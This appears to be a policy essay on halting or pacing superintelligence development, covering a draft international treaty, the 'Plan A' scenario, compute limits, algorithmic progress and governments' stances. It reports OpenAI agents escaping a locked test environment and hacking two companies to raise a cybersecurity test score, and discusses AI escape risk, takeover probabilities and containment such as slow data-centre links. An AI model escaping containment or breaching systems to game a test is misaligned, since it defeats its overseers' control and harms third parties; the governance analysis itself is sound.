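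A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, sixteen chips reach the 10²² threshold in about two weeks but need about four years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who obeys the limit on chips would therefore find it hard to break the limit on training quickly.

This works only while training methods stay the same. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, a job that takes sixteen chips four years now would take them under two months in three years' time. The draft therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence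 work and protection for whistleblowers.

The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join. It could then disrupt their projects in other ways, which presumably include force.

The restrictions would stay in place until the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single internationally monitored project to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt might not last that long. Leaders could one day have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and ending the agreement so that they can build it themselves.

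The draft agreement is already becoming outdated. It restricts training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models. Its designers warned that restricting training would no longer be enough once models could do much of the work of AI research, because researchers could use them to find algorithms that need fewer chips. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models are close to that point, if not past it. An agreement written today would probably also have to regulate what people do with existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections.

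### "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project posted on 9 July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did not act. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions and that every other country follows its own interests, including by cheating.

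Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

1. In the late 2020s a series of alarming models convinces the American government that it can't control the situation while the race goes on. It proposes joint rules to China. China agrees because it has similar fears and is behind, so a tie would be an improvement.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace 98.5% of the existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect.
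3. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a limit on ability, which both countries raise at the same pace.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. The safety of this stage depends mainly on the AIs being unable to escape. For example, the data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.
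5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave four principles behind the plan in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The first is to buy time. The second is to make companies publish all their AI research, though not their customers' conversations, so that outsiders can spot unsafe methods and see what values a company is training into its models. The third is to spread AI widely, which should follow from the first two because slower companies can catch up. The fourth is to make the deal reversible, so that nobody is worse off if it fails.

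Under Plan A, several companies in several countries reach each level of ability at about the same time, and none gets far enough ahead to stop the others. The plan therefore doesn't depend on a friendly first mover. If it works, the companies solve alignment before anybody builds a superintelligence, which would meet the prevention goal without pre-emption.

Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He defends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

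The team also considered a complete and permanent pause, which they call "Plan S". According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, they rejected it because it would probably collapse within a few years or decades, and because a secret project is more likely to succeed the longer the pause lasts. As precedents, Alexander cites the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He adds that while people wait for AI to become safer, they remain exposed to other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered plagues.

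A reader of the announcement objected that the plan neglects politics. Politicians may never accept that superintelligence is coming. If they do, the reader expects the American government to take over the AI companies, since voters dislike them and the law probably allows it. This is a plausible objection to the story but a weaker one to the deal, because Chinese inspectors could in principle visit a government's data centres as well as a company's. The objection to the deal would be stronger if owning the leading AI made a government less willing to share it.

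### Starting in one country

Plan A begins with a treaty, and the people who proposed it soon looked for something that could start sooner. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training, and that Sam Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Fortune (2026) noted that *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from later that month, is careful and slightly vague. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but doesn't demand that anybody slow down yet.

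A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four ways in which the government could do it.

- Stop companies from improving their frontier models at all for a while, for instance by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Make them use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research.
- Let them use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
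- Let independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and set a maximum.

Regulators can rarely tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The second option avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the 25%. A company that used the 25% to make its models more capable would bear the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors.

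The third option resembles Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but with a wait about twenty times as long. The wait would have little effect if AI contributes little to AI research, so even people who doubt that AI will speed up research could accept it.

The group prefers the fourth option in principle, because it rewards a company for being safe and not just for being slow. But it depends on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. It would also permit a high level of risk. In the group's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes the top human experts carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, which regulation in the United States alone might cut to 40%. Keeping the total to 40% would allow each of three companies a risk of about 1% a month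 for about 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. The group estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. MIRI estimates half that catch-up time. By either estimate, a slowdown in one country would gain only a short time, while an international agreement could gain decades.

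### What a temporary halt is worth

Any of these agreements could collapse before alignment research is finished, so some people conclude that a halt only postpones the danger. They are right in some cases.

A halt on building superintelligence could greatly reduce the risk of an unfriendly one even if the halt were certain to collapse eventually. Suppose that the first superintelligence would have a 40% chance of being unfriendly if it arrived today, and that research during a halt cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that the halt has a 10% chance of collapsing at the end of each year, so that it lasts ten years on average, and that somebody builds a superintelligence as soon as it collapses. The chance of a collapse in year *k* is 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, and the risk by then is 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ. The product of the two, summed over all years, is an expected risk of about 19%, less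 than half the original 40%.

If research stands still, the risk stays at 40% however long the halt lasts. The table gives the expected risk for other assumptions.

| Chance of collapse each year | Research cuts risk by 3% a year | By 10% a year | By 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 12% | 7% |
| 10% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 20% | 35% | 26% | 18% |

For values in the middle of the table, halving the chance that an agreement collapses helps about as much as doubling the pace of research, so diplomats who strengthen the agreement can contribute as much as the scientists.

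The choice between MIRI's halt and Plan A depends partly on whether researchers need AIs' help to solve alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve it in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that such AIs would be trustworthy, or that the early ones could solve the problem quickly. If they are right, the extra research under Plan A adds a danger. Suppose the AIs double the pace of research, from 10% a year to 20%, but have a 1% chance each year of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 20%, slightly higher than the 19% without their help.

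A halt can also change who builds the first system, because when an agreement collapses, the lead may go to whoever cheated or cared least about safety. In the example, research done before the collapse multiplies the risk by about 0.47 on average. If this research helps a careless builder as much as anyone else, the halt still lowers the risk unless that builder's starting risk was above about 84%. But careless builders may ignore much of the research. If it lowers their risk by only 5% a year, the threshold falls to about 61%. If they ignore it completely, the threshold falls to 40%.

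Stockpiled chips could make the deal's collapse more dangerous. Kokotajlo expects that if factories keep producing chips during a deal, developers might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power when it fails. The race would then go much faster than the one the deal prevented, leaving less time to notice mistakes. In the example, a faster race that raises every risk by half brings the expected risk from 19% to 28%, still below 40%. The faster race would have to more than double the risks to cancel the benefit of the halt.

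Plan A tries to prevent this by having the two countries destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Governments might not destroy their most valuable machines when they most wanted them, although each could place its newest data centres where the other could reach them. A more drastic remedy is to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country starting from nothing might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give the others plenty of warning. They left this remedy out of their draft because they wanted people to be able to keep using today's AI.

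### Secret projects and cheaper algorithms

Alexander reports that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The open race would finish the same work by 2030, but the secret project's shortage of chips could explain the difference. If progress depends equally on researchers and computing power, as in the formula Cotra used for the speed-up at Anthropic, a project with all the usual researchers but 1.5% of the usual computing power would move at about an eighth of the normal speed, so two years of work would take sixteen. The project would probably have fewer researchers too, which would slow it further.

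The estimate is less reassuring if AI research continues, because a secret project under Plan A could read everything its rivals publish. Scher and colleagues also point out that the risk depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total, since even a small share of a large stock might be enough to train something dangerous.

Improvements in algorithms are the harder problem for any long agreement. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the computation needed for a given result would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A job that takes sixteen chips four years today would then take them about half an hour, and no inspector could find every computer capable of doing it.

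MIRI would prohibit the research, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have companies publish it, so that nobody could profit by keeping a discovery secret. But researchers don't need secrecy to make discoveries. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Publishing may work for a ten-year slowdown, during which the two countries hope to solve alignment before algorithms need too little computing power. A halt of several decades would almost certainly need restrictions on research.

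The historical rate of algorithmic progress may overstate what someone with few chips could do, since some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which switching from an older design to the transformer was equivalent to having about six times as much computing power in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. If most progress is like that, controlling the large data centres also keeps most of the benefit of new algorithms from everyone else.

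Limits on training would not stop developers from making a finished model more capable by letting it calculate for longer when it answers. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this could undermine rules based on the amount of training. Inspectors would then also have to monitor how people run models. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects detailed rules to be much more difficult politically for mobile devices, such as weapons that use AI, than for data centres, which stay in one place.

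### Powers that governments could misuse

To enforce a halt, governments have to track chips, monitor researchers and punish countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that can do this could also spy on its critics or exempt favoured companies from the rules.

Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and that shared control and narrow legal powers would limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive for people who expect superintelligence soon, but for anyone else it means accepting real new powers to prevent a speculative danger. MIRI itself rates the risk of lock-in as medium for both a halt and light-touch regulation.

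Rules can be designed to be harder to abuse. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the other countries check that it does, so there is no world regulator to capture. The AI Futures Project also notes that a fixed rule, such as requiring 70% of computing power to go to customers, is harder to use against a company the government dislikes than an assessor's opinion about risk is.

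A halt led by two superpowers resembles pre-emption in that a few people decide what everyone else may build and stop those who disagree. Unlike pre-emption, a halt doesn't need an AI that can overpower every rival, and its leaders can watch each other, though that may not reassure countries outside the leadership very much.

### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that people would also die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a friendly superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

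In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living about 1,400 more years. Launching it now with a probability *x* of killing everyone gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold for *x* would be 33%.

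This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets research reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years, and longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. With the numbers from the halt example, a 40% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his model is about seven years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. One more year of research would save about 2% of people from the AI, but about 2% would die during that year. So even his way of counting can support a substantial slowdown.

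The model probably understates how long people should wait, because it assumes a constant risk of death. With an average of 40 years left to live, that means 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, and at that rate the best delay is about 17 years. The right answer lies between the model's estimate and 17 years, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

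Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges that very long delays can be best for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent all those lives. Measured by average lifespan, a 97% chance that everybody dies is the same as a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the second, which suggests that average lifespan isn't all that matters.

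In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But even Bostrom finds that, under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, so that researchers can work on the real system. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. A developer following Bostrom's advice might pass the point where it does before noticing.

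Fewer people would die under Plan A than under a complete halt, because people could use AIs as capable as the best human scientists from the mid-2030s. Alexander expects these AIs to cure cancer by 2035. If he is even roughly right, the medical case against stopping just short of superintelligence is much weaker than the case against stopping at today's AI.

### Where governments stand

No major government had committed to a halt by early December 2026. President Trump and the leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies can develop AI, but most of the pacing proposals also need auditors inside the companies.

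Trump's remarks on regulating AI have been inconsistent. In September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he accepted "guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His condition about China is at least compatible with an agreement that binds both countries. Congress has also heard the case for such an agreement from Kokotajlo, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project.

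On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The court can't stop Chinese developers, so on the AI Futures Project's estimate, a victory would delay development by about a year unless other countries followed.

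China's recent proposals concern who gets its technology, not how fast anyone develops it. On 16 October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. Its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft shows that China is willing to regulate AI companies for national security, but it gives little sign of whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

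The United States and China could discuss a halt or slowdown through their existing AI dialogue. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use this dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks a treaty on superintelligence between the two countries is possible. The governments could prepare for verification before either wants a halt, and Alexander reports that the necessary equipment would take one to two years to develop.
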